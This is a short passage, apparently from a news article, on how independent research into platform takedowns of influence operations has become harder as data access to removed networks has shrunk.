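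Independent checks could limit that damage, but they have become harder to do. Twitter used to give outside researchers data on the networks it removed, and the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. Clemson's researchers now often have to work with counts of posts that contain certain words, because the posts themselves have become harder and more expensive to collect. When DiResta and her colleagues still had the full data, the evidence did not always support the platform's description of a network.
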